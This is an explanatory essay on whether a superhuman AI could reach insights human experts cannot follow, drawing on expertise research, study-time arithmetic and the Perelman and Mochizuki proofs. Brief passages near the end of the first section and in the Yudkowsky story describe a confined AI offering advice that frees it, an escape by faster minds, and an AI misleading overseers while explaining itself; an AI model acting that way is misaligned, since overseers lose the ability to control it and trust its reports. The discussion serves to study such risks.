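# Could a superhuman AI reach insights that human experts cannot follow?

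## The argument, and what it means to follow an insight

A beginner who opens a research paper in a specialist field such as immunology or algebraic geometry understands almost none of it. The paper's author learned the field by means open to anyone: reading, listening to teachers, working problems, getting them wrong and trying again. The author has no special faculty that the beginner lacks, only ten or twenty years of this work and whatever they have retained from it.

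An argument about artificial intelligence extends the comparison. Suppose that a machine learned as people do, but forgot nothing and had far more time. It might then be as far ahead of the leading experts in a field as the author is ahead of the beginner, and some of its conclusions might puzzle them as the paper puzzles the beginner. The argument is part of the debate about superintelligence, the usual name for a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds across most intellectual work. The practical claim that experts could not follow the machine in the time they have is easily confused with the claim that they could not follow it in principle, however much they were taught, but the two claims need different support.

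### The premises

Four premises lead to the practical claim:

1. Understanding a result requires prerequisites, meaning concepts or earlier results that a person must learn before the new one makes sense.
2. A learner with the same learning process, more time and no forgetting would build longer chains of prerequisites than any person can.
3. Nobody could put some of the results at the ends of those chains in terms that today's experts already have.
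4. Explanation could not close the gap in the time available.

If all four hold, the experts face a practical gap: teaching could close it, but not soon enough for them. The claim in principle needs one more premise:

5. No amount of teaching would suffice, even with unlimited time and unlimited notes.

The comparison with the beginner does not support premise 5. Every specialist was once a beginner, so the comparison counts, if anything, against a gap in principle. Premise 5 therefore needs another argument, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one. David Deutsch holds that people can understand anything that has an explanation, while defenders of cognitive closure hold that a mind may be unable, by its nature, to form the concepts that some truths require.

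Premise 1 is the safest, and research on how novices read supports it. Premise 3 is easy to misread. It means that no statement of readable length, in vocabulary the experts command, would convey the result. In a looser sense, experts already have the terms for any new piece of mathematics, because a mathematician can always define a new word using older ones. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024), by a fellow of XLab, the University of Chicago's existential-risk laboratory, gives the example of a modern physicist who arrives in the year 500 with a load of electronics and has to explain how it works. The audience would struggle because each answer would depend on another idea they had never met, and that idea on another, not because they were stupid. But this example shows only a practical gap, since people much like them did eventually learn the physics.

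The same essay suggests that premise 3 is more likely to hold for theoretical concepts than for everyday ones. It argues that an advanced AI would probably keep something close to our concepts of dogs, tables and roundness, because there may be no better way to pick such things out. Nobody has had to replace the concept of a dog, but physicists have replaced most of what the ancient Greeks believed about the basic structure of matter, and a machine that went on doing physics and mathematics would likely go on replacing theoretical concepts. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, asks a related question about whether our present stock of concepts is closed, meaning that we could get by with it, or whether we will always need new ones.

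One counterargument, which the XLab fellow grants has some merit, is that a machine that masters a human language may also pick up that language's concepts. That would give the machine and the experts a common starting point, but it would not stop the machine from building further.

Premise 3 also requires the results to matter. The forum writer Davidmanheim observes in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* that anyone can make a puzzle that nobody can solve. He asks whether important domains have solutions that a superintelligent AI could understand robustly but people could not.

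### Checking, understanding and following

Checking a conclusion means establishing that it is correct, either step by step or by a test, whether or not the person checking sees why it is correct. Understanding it means grasping why it is correct, well enough to explain it, adapt it and apply it to new cases. Following it means coming to understand it from the explanation given.

Someone can work out 347 × 286 by long multiplication, get 99,242, and confirm it on a calculator. This checks the answer but doesn't explain why long multiplication works, and a child can use the method for years without knowing why.

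Adding the odd numbers in order from 1 always gives a square number: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The calculator can confirm this case by case. To see why it is always true, picture a square of tiles with n on each side. To make each side one tile longer, you lay n tiles along one edge, n along the next, and one in the corner. That is 2n + 1 tiles, which is always the next odd number.

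A reader who sees this has followed the explanation and can use it in ways that a calculator check alone does not allow. For instance, the reader can tell that 11 + 13 + 15 + 17 + 19 must be 75, because it equals what is left when a square of side 5 is removed from a square of side 10. With a little more effort, the reader can extend the idea to cubes, where going from side n to side n + 1 takes 3n² + 3n + 1 blocks, and predict that 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 will make 64.

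A proof does not guarantee this sort of understanding. The identity n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)² proves every case of the odd-number rule at once, and a person or a computer can verify each symbol in it without thinking of tiles. A reader can confirm every line of a long proof and still have no idea why the lines come in that order. Computers have checked some machine-made proofs of 2026 that mathematicians do not yet understand.

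The argument is about whether experts can follow a result, and an expert who cannot follow one may still be able to check it. Understanding also comes in degrees. A specialist may grasp the plan of a proof but miss the reason for one step, or see the reason for every step but be unable to adapt any of them. The premises simplify this by treating a gap as either present or absent.

### What "the same learning process" means

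Premise 2 holds fixed the way the learner turns experience and instruction into knowledge. The learner starts from what it knows, takes in examples and explanations, tries things out, and builds new concepts on old ones. The premise varies the number of hours, how fast they pass, and how much stays in memory. It should also hold fixed the number of ideas the learner can consider at once. A machine that could consider ten thousand items at once would differ from us in more than time and storage, and the argument would then rest on a much bolder assumption.

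*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 forum essay, draws a similar distinction. It defines an untrained learner as a prior (a starting judgement of how likely various models of the world are), some initial goals, and a learning algorithm. Two learners could share all three and still end up knowing quite different things, because the rest of their knowledge comes from what they observe.

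Whether any real machine fits the description is a separate question. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes describes the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, and notes that humans invented farming, science and rocket ships without any change to the brain's design. He expects some future AI to use this kind of algorithm. He does not think large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, work this way, though he estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance think those models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. If Byrnes is right, premise 2 describes a machine that nobody has yet built. For language models it is an idealisation, and a fairly cautious one, because the only advantages it assumes are time and memory. A machine that learned in some stranger way might be hard to follow for that reason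 too.

An AI that learns only from people could still learn things people don't know, according to the section *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* in the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent years recording the positions of the planets but never found the law behind them. Suppose an AI had read only texts from before 1602 and was trained to predict the next position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the system helped predict when Mars would appear to reverse direction, so the AI would have reason to work out how planets move, even though Brahe had not.

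The example counts against the objection, with two reservations. First, according to a note to the same page, language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics, so a model can predict well without learning the law. Second, the machine in the example surpasses Brahe but reaches nothing he could not have followed. Kepler found the elliptical orbits from Brahe's data, and students now learn about them at school.

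A mind with more time also needs something to think about. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another forum essay, contains the objection that intelligence is not separable from knowledge of the world, so a very fast mind that knew nothing would not be superintelligent. Premise 2 survives this objection if the extra hours bring extra experience, or in subjects like mathematics, where thinking can replace much of the experience.

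### Speed and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named two kinds of superior mind. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*, Effective Altruism Forum wiki). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). The second definition is nearly circular, but Bostrom clarifies it by comparison with the difference between people and other animals, or between people with and without a particular cognitive ability, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5* (2014).

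The practical claim needs only a speed superintelligence with an excellent memory. Bostrom thinks one is possible partly because electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons. A machine would not necessarily think ten million times faster, though, because it may need many more component steps for each thought. The claim in principle needs more, and even a quality superintelligence may not be enough to support it. The *Superintelligence 5* summary says such a mind can carry out tasks that humans "just can't in practice", but humans may still be able to learn the solutions to those tasks.

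Bostrom distinguishes between direct and indirect reach. The two forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach because they are good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because either could eventually build the other. A machine that is merely fast might therefore design a mind of a better kind. Premise 2 can lead to premise 5 in this way, but only with the added assumption that better kinds of mind exist, with thoughts that no human could learn to think.

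People who talk of "better" minds usually also assume that intelligences form a single line from lower to higher, with humans as a benchmark along it, a view described in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Premises 1 to 4 do not depend on this ranking. A machine could be far ahead of the experts in one branch of mathematics, behind a child at tying shoelaces, and still reach a result that the experts could not follow.

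### Where the argument comes from

None of the early writers states all four premises together. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person in every intellectual activity and would design better machines. He said it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good evidently expected that people could use what the machine told them.

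Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came closer to premise 2. "Speed is what distinguishes intelligence," he wrote in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*. He estimated that flight took a trillion bird-years to evolve, while people worked it out in hundreds of person-years.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vinge (1993) doubted that speed mattered most. He called a mind that only thinks fast "weakly" superhuman, and he thought most speculation about superintelligence considered only this kind. Strong superhumanity, in his view, would involve more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of canine life.

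The dog presumably would not reach human insights, but this weakens premise 2 less than it seems to. The premise relies on the human learning process, and human learning does accumulate, over a career and over centuries. The example does show that more time does not help a mind whose learning does not accumulate. Vinge saw a limit even for minds like ours. He thought that after a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person.

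Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines humanity in the position of the machine. The stars begin to flicker, sending a grid of about four million bits at one bit per second, then stop for ten years before sending the next. People study each grid during the gap, and from a handful of them they work out that they are looking at a world with five dimensions and infer much of its physics. The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim. By the end, half a billion years have passed for humanity and three days for the senders, a ratio of roughly sixty billion to one, and humanity has used that time to escape into the senders' world without their suspecting it.

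The story has a weakness as support for the argument, and Yudkowsky is open about it. His humans have an average IQ of 140, and the senders' Einsteins might be the equivalent of human undergraduates, so the humans win by thinking better as well as faster. The story also doesn't show whether the senders could follow an explanation, because nobody gives them one.

Later writers have supplied other parts of the argument. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Sotala draws on research on human expertise to consider how far AI could exceed people. Venkatesh Rao proposes that AI is better understood as "Artificial Time" than as artificial intelligence, because a language model has read more than a person could in a thousand years. He draws the hopeful conclusion that people who train with such machines absorb some of that experience in digested form.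 He suggests that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who grew up with strong chess programs, is in effect 200 years old, though he admits he made up the number. If machines can pass on their experience so easily, premise 4 is in some doubt.

### Why it matters for catastrophic risk

The argument bears on catastrophic risk because people may have to act on advice they cannot assess, even if they could learn to follow it eventually. If a government has a week to respond to an epidemic, it helps little that its scientists could understand the AI's plan after ten years of teaching. Vinge imagined a mind confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of its thought takes about half a minute of theirs. He had little doubt that over some years of its own time, it could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. The XLab fellow worried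 that an AI that reasons with concepts we lack could easily lie or mislead us even while explaining itself, and that researchers inspecting its internal workings would find the deception harder to catch. Honest advice can also be hard to assess. Davidmanheim gives the example of a therapy to reverse ageing, where someone would have to judge whether the treatment might have unexpected effects years later.

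## Why specialist texts defeat novices

A novice who cannot understand a specialist paper might lack reading skill, vocabulary, practice or ability. Premise 1 attributes the difficulty to missing prerequisites. Psychologists have compared experts with beginners for more than fifty years, and much of their research bears on this explanation.

### What readers need to know beforehand

The best-known evidence comes from *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (Recht and Leslie, 1988), which divided 64 junior high school students into four groups of 16 by reading ability (good or poor) and knowledge of baseball (high or low). Each student silently read an account of half an inning, acted it out by moving figures, and retold it in words. After a filler task, the students summarised the game and sorted sentences from the passage by importance.

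Students who knew more about baseball did better on every measure, and Recht and Leslie found no sign that the benefit depended on how well a student could read. The literacy researcher Shanahan notes that reading skill contributed less to comprehension than knowledge of baseball did. Edutopia's *Research Zeroes In on a Barrier to Reading (Plus, Tips for Teachers)* quotes the researchers as saying that good readers who knew little about baseball recalled and summarised the game no better than poor readers who knew little about it.

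Sixteen students is a small group. In *Some context on context*, Seidenberg (2020) calls the experiment a small behavioural study and complains that many people know only a simplified version of it. The experiment also tested memory more than understanding, since a student might move the figures correctly without understanding why the players ran where they did.

In a much larger study, *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?*, O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini (2019) gave 3,534 high school students a test of background knowledge and then a reading test on ecology. Below a certain level of knowledge, students who knew slightly more understood hardly any better. Above that level, comprehension rose steeply with knowledge. Some words, such as "ecosystem" and "habitat", predicted the threshold better than others.

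We would expect this pattern if Premise 1 is true. If a text requires five ideas together, a reader who knows one of them gains little by learning a second. But there are other possible explanations. The researchers measured knowledge without teaching anyone, so the students who knew more ecology may have been stronger in other ways too. Guessing may also have blurred the differences among the lowest scores, flattening the relationship at the bottom.

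### One sentence and nine definitions

The abstract of the ecology study is itself a specialist text. It includes the words "Broken-line regression revealed a knowledge threshold" and gives the relationship between comprehension and knowledge as β = 0.18 below the threshold and β = 0.81 above it. To understand this, someone who has never studied statistics needs roughly the following definitions. Each layer in the table uses terms from the layers above it.

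| Layer | Term | Meaning | Needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Scatter plot | A graph with a dot for each student, showing knowledge across and comprehension upwards | School arithmetic |
| 1 | Mean | The sum of the scores divided by the number of students | School arithmetic |
| 2 | Slope | How far a line on the graph rises for each step to the right | Scatter plot |
| 2 | Residual | The vertical distance between a dot and a line | Scatter plot |
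| 2 | Standard deviation | The square root of the average squared distance from the mean, a measure of how widely scores spread | Mean |
| 3 | Regression | Finding the line that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible | Residual |
| 3 | β | The slope when both scores are in standard deviations | Slope, standard deviation |
| 4 | Broken-line regression | A regression that uses two lines with different slopes, joined at a point | Regression, slope |
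| 5 | Knowledge threshold | The knowledge score at which the two lines join | Broken-line regression |

With these nine definitions, arranged in five layers, the reader can interpret the numbers. Among students below the threshold, one who scores a standard deviation higher on knowledge than another will, on average, score only about a fifth of a standard deviation higher on comprehension. Above the threshold, the difference will be about four fifths of a standard deviation.

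How many rows a reader needs depends on what they already know. Most adults learned about means at school, and someone who has taken a statistics course may need only the last two rows. A complete beginner could probably learn all nine in an afternoon. A similar table for a paper on algebraic geometry would have many more rows, and a single one might take a textbook chapter to explain.

Without any of this, a reader can still get the gist that a little knowledge doesn't help much until you have enough. But a reader who has only the gist can't ask whether a smooth curve would fit the dots as well as two straight lines do. If it would, the change might be gradual, with no threshold. Understanding a result includes being able to raise such questions, and raising this one takes four of the five layers.

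### Chunking

Even a reader who has learned all nine definitions will find the sentence hard at first, because understanding it means holding several of them in mind at once, and short-term memory is small. Experts work around this limit by chunking, which means storing a familiar pattern as one unit. You do this when you read "regression" as one word rather than ten letters, and a statistician presumably does it with the whole phrase "broken-line regression".

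The classic evidence for chunking comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters considered no more moves than weaker players and searched no deeper, but could rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. The players looked at each position for five seconds and then tried to set it up from memory. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On the first attempt, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. On nine new positions from a book of chess puzzles, they got 81, 49 and 33 per cent right.

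Chase and Simon also tested the players on positions with the pieces scattered at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. A companion article, *Skill in Chess* (Simon and Chase, 1973), reports that everyone from master to novice recalled three or four pieces on average. The master's better memory was evidently limited to arrangements like those he had seen before.

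When a player put down two pieces less than about two seconds apart, the pieces were usually related. For instance, one defended the other, or they were pawns standing side by side. After a longer pause, the next piece was related to the last one only about as often as chance would predict. Chase and Simon concluded that each quick burst of placements was one chunk. They proposed that short-term memory holds a label for each chunk, which the player uses to retrieve the pieces from long-term memory. If a master can remember 20 pieces with room for only about five labels, the chunks must average about four pieces each.

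Three players are too few to settle much, and later work has corrected the result for random boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed the experiments and found that the strongest group did better than the weakest in 12 of 13 cases. The exception was Chase and Simon's experiment, where the master did worse than the beginner. On random boards, players recall roughly one extra piece for every 400 points of Elo rating, the scale used to rank chess players, compared with about five extra pieces on real positions. Gobet and Simon think stronger players do slightly better on random boards because they know more patterns, some of which occasionally turn up by chance.

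In *Templates in Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon showed players up to five boards in succession, and the best players remembered more pieces than the original theory predicted. They extended the theory by adding another kind of stored structure, which they called a template, but kept the basic idea that experts rely on a large store of familiar patterns.

That store is large and specific. In *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon estimated that a master knows some 50,000 chunks. They also found that players remember a position less well in mirror image, even though reflecting a board doesn't change which pieces attack which. They inferred that a chunk is a pattern of particular pieces on particular squares. Simon and Chase thought that reaching a high level took about 10,000 hours of practice over some ten years. But this learning seems to start early. Petrova (2026),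 in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, reports new research in which even beginners handled real positions quite differently from random ones.

### What experts see in a problem

An experiment on physics problems comes closer to testing understanding than tests of memory for chess positions do. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) compared eight advanced PhD students in physics, the experts, with eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics, the novices. Without using pencil and paper, everyone sorted the same 24 textbook problems into groups according to how they would solve them.

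The novices grouped problems by what the problems mentioned, while the experts grouped them by the law of physics that would solve them. All eight novices put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven put together two about blocks on a slope. Six of the eight experts paired two problems that looked nothing alike but could both be solved using conservation of energy. The experts were also slower at first, taking about 45 seconds per problem compared with the novices' 30. Both groups made a similar number of piles, 8.4 on average for the experts and 8.6 for the novices, and both sorted the problems in nearly the same way when they repeated the task.

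To test this explanation, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems, combining objects and laws so that sorting by one would give different groups from sorting by the other. One novice sorted entirely by appearances. He labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy, though solving them required conservation of momentum. A fourth-year physics student used the laws but kept splitting the groups by object. A graduate student sorted by law and disagreed with the researchers about four problems. A professor who had already spent considerable time on the problems disagreed about one. One person at each level is too few to establish how expertise develops, but the results suggest that students take years to see problems as a physicist does, even with lectures and textbooks.

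In another part of the study, eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was. The graduate students circled fewer words, nearly all of which the novices had also circled. The novices had found the right words but could infer less from them. When two physicists explained how they would approach the problems, they often relied on facts that the text did not state. For example, they inferred from phrases like "neglecting friction" that there were no external forces.

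The contrast between experts and novices is less sharp than it sounds. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that superficial similarities between problems clearly hurt experts' performance too, and that novices could use principles, though they relied mostly on appearances.

### The curse of knowledge

Novices struggle with specialist texts partly because of the way experts write. People who know something well find it hard to imagine not knowing it, a problem called the curse of knowledge. An author who has used a term every day for ten years may not notice that it needs explaining.

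The usual illustration is an experiment from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 Stanford dissertation. One person tapped out the rhythm of a well-known song while another tried to name it. The tappers, part of a group of about fifty students according to Gizmodo, expected their listeners to succeed about half the time. Listeners identified only three of 120 songs, or 2.5 per cent, according to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, but the listeners heard only knocking. Newton explained the tappers' error by saying that people don't realise how little of what is in their minds comes through in what they do.

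This experiment supports premise 1 less than it may appear to. The songs were familiar, such as "Happy Birthday to You", so the listeners generally had the knowledge they needed, and a tapper could have conveyed the song by humming. The experiment does show that people who understand something can badly misjudge how much of it they have conveyed. So when a reader can't follow a paper, the cause may be a missing prerequisite or just a bad explanation, and a better explanation may be much quicker to supply than ten years of training.

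### From novices to experts

These experiments support Premise 1. What people can understand depends heavily on what they already know, and general ability does not reliably make up for missing knowledge. However, the argument applies this finding to leading experts trying to understand a machine's work, and none of the experiments tested people in that position.

The closest comparison to an expert reading a superhuman AI's result is the chess master looking at a random board. Without familiar patterns to recognise, the master lost nearly all of his advantage, and an expert might be similarly lost on first meeting a result built from concepts that nobody else has used. But a correct new theorem, unlike the random board, would have a structure to learn, and the expert could study it for longer than five seconds. The chess result therefore suggests that experts would be puzzled at first, but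 it doesn't show how long they would stay puzzled.

Experts also start with far more knowledge than novices. A geometer reading a machine's new result already has the lower layers of definitions and may be missing only the top ones. In the ecology study, readers above the threshold gained the most from knowing more, which is encouraging if experts are above it too. But the students were reading a school test. The threshold for a research paper could be almost anywhere, and would depend in part on how many new layers the machine had added.

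Experts may also be better at general reasoning. When a claim makes no sense, a good scientist knows to try a simple case, look for a counterexample, and find the first unfamiliar term and ask what it means. Chi's physicists may have been doing something like this when they spent longer than the novices on each problem. *Checking the academic selection argument* (Sala, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2017) notes that experts in several fields, including science and mathematics, do better than other people on intelligence tests. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) reviewed many studies and found that stronger chess players tend to have higher cognitive ability. In 1996, Gobet and Simon had concluded from the few studies then available that chess players had no such advantage.

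It is harder to say how much this helps with unfamiliar material. More able people may be more likely to become experts in the first place. In the baseball study, good readers got little benefit from their skill when they didn't know the game, although a schoolchild's reading ability is a poor stand-in for a scientist's methods. Knowing a lot may not even make it easier to learn more. The education writer Carl Hendrick describes a recent experiment by Zachary Buchin and Neil Mulligan, run over five or six days, that cast doubt on this common assumption.

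An expert trying to follow a new machine result may be worse off in one respect than a novice learning physics or chess. People have spent a long time making those subjects easier to learn. The problems in Chi's experiment came from a textbook that takes students from the motion of particles to the balance of solid bodies, with exercises along the way. A student who gets stuck can also ask someone who already understands. The expert might have no textbook, no exercises and no colleague who already understood the result, unless the machine could teach it.

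The ten years it takes to master chess are a poor guide to how long an expert would need to follow a superhuman AI's insight, because experience might shorten the time and the lack of teaching might lengthen it. Better comparisons are the mathematicians who had to understand proofs that colleagues had worked on alone for years, and the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and whose games had no textbook to explain them.

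## What more time and perfect memory would add

In Premise 2, the learner learns as humans do but has more time and memory. "More time" can mean learning faster or learning for longer. Writers on superintelligence often add a larger working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at any moment. These changes would help a learner in different ways, and only some would lengthen its chains of prerequisites.

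### Four advantages

Speed alone brings the same conclusions sooner. A machine that thought 1,000 times faster than a person would do forty years' worth of thinking in about two weeks. If it stopped there, it would know roughly what a person can learn in one good career, and experts could learn from it much as students learn from a professor.

New conclusions come from thinking for longer. A scientist has perhaps forty working years, and the next generation spends much of its time relearning what the last one knew. A mind that worked for 1,000 years would need only one education. But if it worked at human speed, experts could study each result while it looked for the next, and they would never fall far behind. The practical gap therefore depends on both how long the mind works and how fast, because experts fall behind when it builds a long series of results faster than they can learn them.

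People also forget. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel list how quickly we lose skills and facts among the well-known weaknesses of human minds compared with machines. Libraries make up for some of this, but they can't remind a mathematician of a lemma she read thirty years ago when it becomes useful. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala describes much of mathematical problem-solving as having a stock of procedures to try and recognising when a known result is relevant. A learner that forgot nothing would have a larger stock, and might connect results that no single person remembers together.

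A larger working memory would let the learner consider ideas with many interacting parts. Sotala cites an estimate that people's mental simulations involve only about three causes and six steps. One professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market system. Less sophisticated experts could name only two of these factors and ran no simulation. Chunking stretches the limit but, by premise 2, does not remove it. Removing it might take more than extra memory hardware, since Sotala notes that differences in working memory between people may come from how well they separate relevant information from irrelevant.

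Sotala considers how far a machine with such advantages could exceed human experts. He thinks an expert is someone who has learned which few features of a situation matter and can use them to recognise what to do or imagine what will happen next. Chess players, for example, improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move and working out why they guessed wrong. People can do this tiring exercise only for limited periods, but a machine with enough computing power could do it with everything it observed. He also cites the "superforecasters", volunteers who did best in a large forecasting contest. Their predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than other entrants' 100 days ahead.

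Sotala concludes that AI could substantially outperform people in many fields, though he can't say by how much. But outperforming people doesn't necessarily mean reasoning in ways they can't follow. The superforecaster Bill Flack had to estimate how likely investigators were to find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He asked whether traces could survive for several years, then who might have put them there, and whether each suspect had the means. Anyone can follow this reasoning, even if few people would have done it as well.

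### How long would study take?

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a machine thinks at 1,000 times human speed for one calendar year, giving it 1,000 years of thought. Studying a result usually takes less time than discovering it, because the student can skip the dead ends. The table gives the study time if studying takes a fiftieth or a tenth as long as discovery.

| How the 1,000 years of thought divide | Study time at a fiftieth | Study time at a tenth |
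| --- | --- | --- |
| One chain of 1,000 years | 20 years | 100 years |
| Ten independent branches of 100 years | 2 years for each | 10 years for each |
| 100 independent branches of 10 years | About ten weeks for each | 1 year for each |

The machine has done the same amount of thinking in every row. At a fiftieth, one person would still need 20 years to learn all 100 short branches, but 100 experts could take one each and finish in about ten weeks. They can't divide the single chain like this, because nobody can understand the last part without the parts before it. The time experts need therefore depends on the length of the longest chain, not the total amount of work. A machine that made a great many short, separate discoveries would occupy many experts, but they could understand each discovery fairly quickly.

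The same arithmetic shows when experts could keep pace. Multiplying the machine's speed by the fraction gives the years of study experts need for each year the machine spends extending the chain, here 1,000 × 1/50 = 20. They keep up only if the result is 1 or less, so at a fiftieth the machine can be no more than 50 times faster than they are. At 1,000 times, it could add another 20,000 years of thought while they studied its first 1,000.

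A single chain of 1,000 years is an extreme case. A real thinker would spend much of that time on dead ends and side results, so the longest chain would be shorter than 1,000 years. Experts could also shorten their study by taking some earlier results on trust, as mathematicians do when they cite a theorem whose proof they have never read, but they would then understand only part of the chain.

### The burden of knowledge

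Human researchers already have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008) that innovators respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly. Both responses reduce what each person can do alone, so innovators rely more on teams.

*Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2005) found that the age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their noted work rose by about six years over the twentieth century, and the age at which they began producing major ideas rose by about eight. According to *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (2017), close to 18 per cent of lead researchers on projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health were 36 or younger in 1980, but only about 3 per cent were by 2010. Longer training may explain part of this, though fiercer competition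 for jobs and grants would have the same effect.

*Ben Jones on the Burden of Knowledge* (Klein, 2009) quotes another of Jones's findings, from data on inventors. They specialise more and work in teams more in deeper areas of knowledge, but their age at first invention varies little between fields. Inventors in deep fields apparently learn a narrower part of the subject instead of studying for many more years. This works if knowledge consists mostly of separate branches, like the bottom row of the table, but it wouldn't help with a single long chain, where a specialist needs every step. So human research may not have produced many chains that take nearly a whole career to learn, and it offers little direct evidence about longer ones.

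Other evidence is mixed too. The essay *against the burden of knowledge* notes that working in several fields has become less common and less rewarding for researchers, as we would expect if each field took longer to learn. Another test looks at disruption. A paper or patent is disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the work it was based on. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021) found that, as expected, papers were less disruptive when more work had recently appeared, but the opposite was true of patents.

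*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) mathematically models researchers who can either make a discovery or learn what others have found. As the community grows, they have to spend more of their time learning, and progress increases only with the square root of their number, so 1,000 researchers advance about 32 times as fast as one. A mind that thought alone for 1,000 years would already know its own earlier results, so it might build a longer chain of discoveries than 1,000 people could in a year.

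Specialisation also makes it harder for experts to judge each other's work. The philosopher Elijah Millgram argues in *The Great Endarkenment* (2015) that specialists have their own standards for what counts as a good argument, which outsiders can't properly apply. An engineer who relies on a statistician, for example, may be unable to tell whether the statistician has argued well. If Millgram is right, experts who can't judge a machine's result would be in a position they already know from relying on other specialists. But some other specialists can usually assess a human expert's work, while the argument about superhuman AI concerns results that nobody can follow.

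### Perelman and Mochizuki

Two mathematicians have been in a position close to the machine's: they worked largely alone for years, then presented experts with the result. Grigori Perelman, a Russian, spent about seven years on the Poincaré conjecture. It says, roughly, that a finite three-dimensional space without an edge must be a kind of sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. In 2002 and 2003 he posted three papers online, fewer than 70 pages in total.

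The papers left out many details, and several teams worked for about three years to fill them in. By 2006, specialists agreed that the proof was correct. Perelman had made their work easier by building on Ricci flow, a method Richard Hamilton introduced in 1982 for gradually smoothing out a curved space. Other geometers already knew the method, so they only had to learn what Perelman had added to it. He also answered their questions during a lecture tour of the United States.

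Three years of study for seven years of discovery is a ratio of about 0.4, much higher than a fiftieth. At that rate, a chain of 1,000 years would take more than 400 years to study. The comparison is rough because the teams had other work and were checking every detail as well as trying to follow the proof. Students can now learn the proof faster from the books those teams wrote. But the first experts to receive a machine's result would have no such books, so a fiftieth may be too optimistic for them.

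In 2012, after working mostly alone for more than a decade, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers totaling about 500 pages. He claimed to have proved the abc conjecture, which concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Roughly, it implies that if a and b are both divisible by high powers of small primes, c usually isn't. Mochizuki's argument relied on a large theory he had invented, and even leading number theorists struggled to read it.

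In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week with Shinichi Mochizuki in Kyoto and concluded that one essential step in his proof had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A journal that he edits published the papers in 2021, though he took no part in that decision. A small group of mathematicians say they understand and accept the proof, but most number theorists remain unconvinced. The dispute was still open in late 2025, when Mochizuki supported writing the argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

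In the first months, both cases looked much the same from outside, because in each a respected mathematician had produced a long argument that almost nobody could follow. An argument that experts can't follow may be beyond them, or it may be wrong. Premise 3 concerns results at the ends of real chains of prerequisites, so the experts' confusion alone can't show that a machine has reached such a result.

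### Would the chains keep growing?

A mind that thinks for 1,000 years without new observations may run out of evidence. This happens even in *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky's story about a humanity that thinks billions of times faster than the aliens signalling to it. After ten years of work on the first grid of flickering stars, scientists still have two leading theories. One describes objects in five dimensions, and the other treats the grid as a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change according to fixed rules. The first 128 bits of the second grid favour the five-dimensional theory, and the scientists have to revise their physics again after the third grid. Extra time helped them form good hypotheses, but they needed new data to choose between the two theories.

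Yudkowsky draws a different lesson, that people make poor use of the evidence they have. He writes that one more bit of information can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, but that scientists come nowhere near this limit. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. This claim is not a finding, and considering a theory is much easier than knowing that it is true. A webcam also couldn't measure an apple's fall precisely enough to tell Einstein's theory from Newton's.

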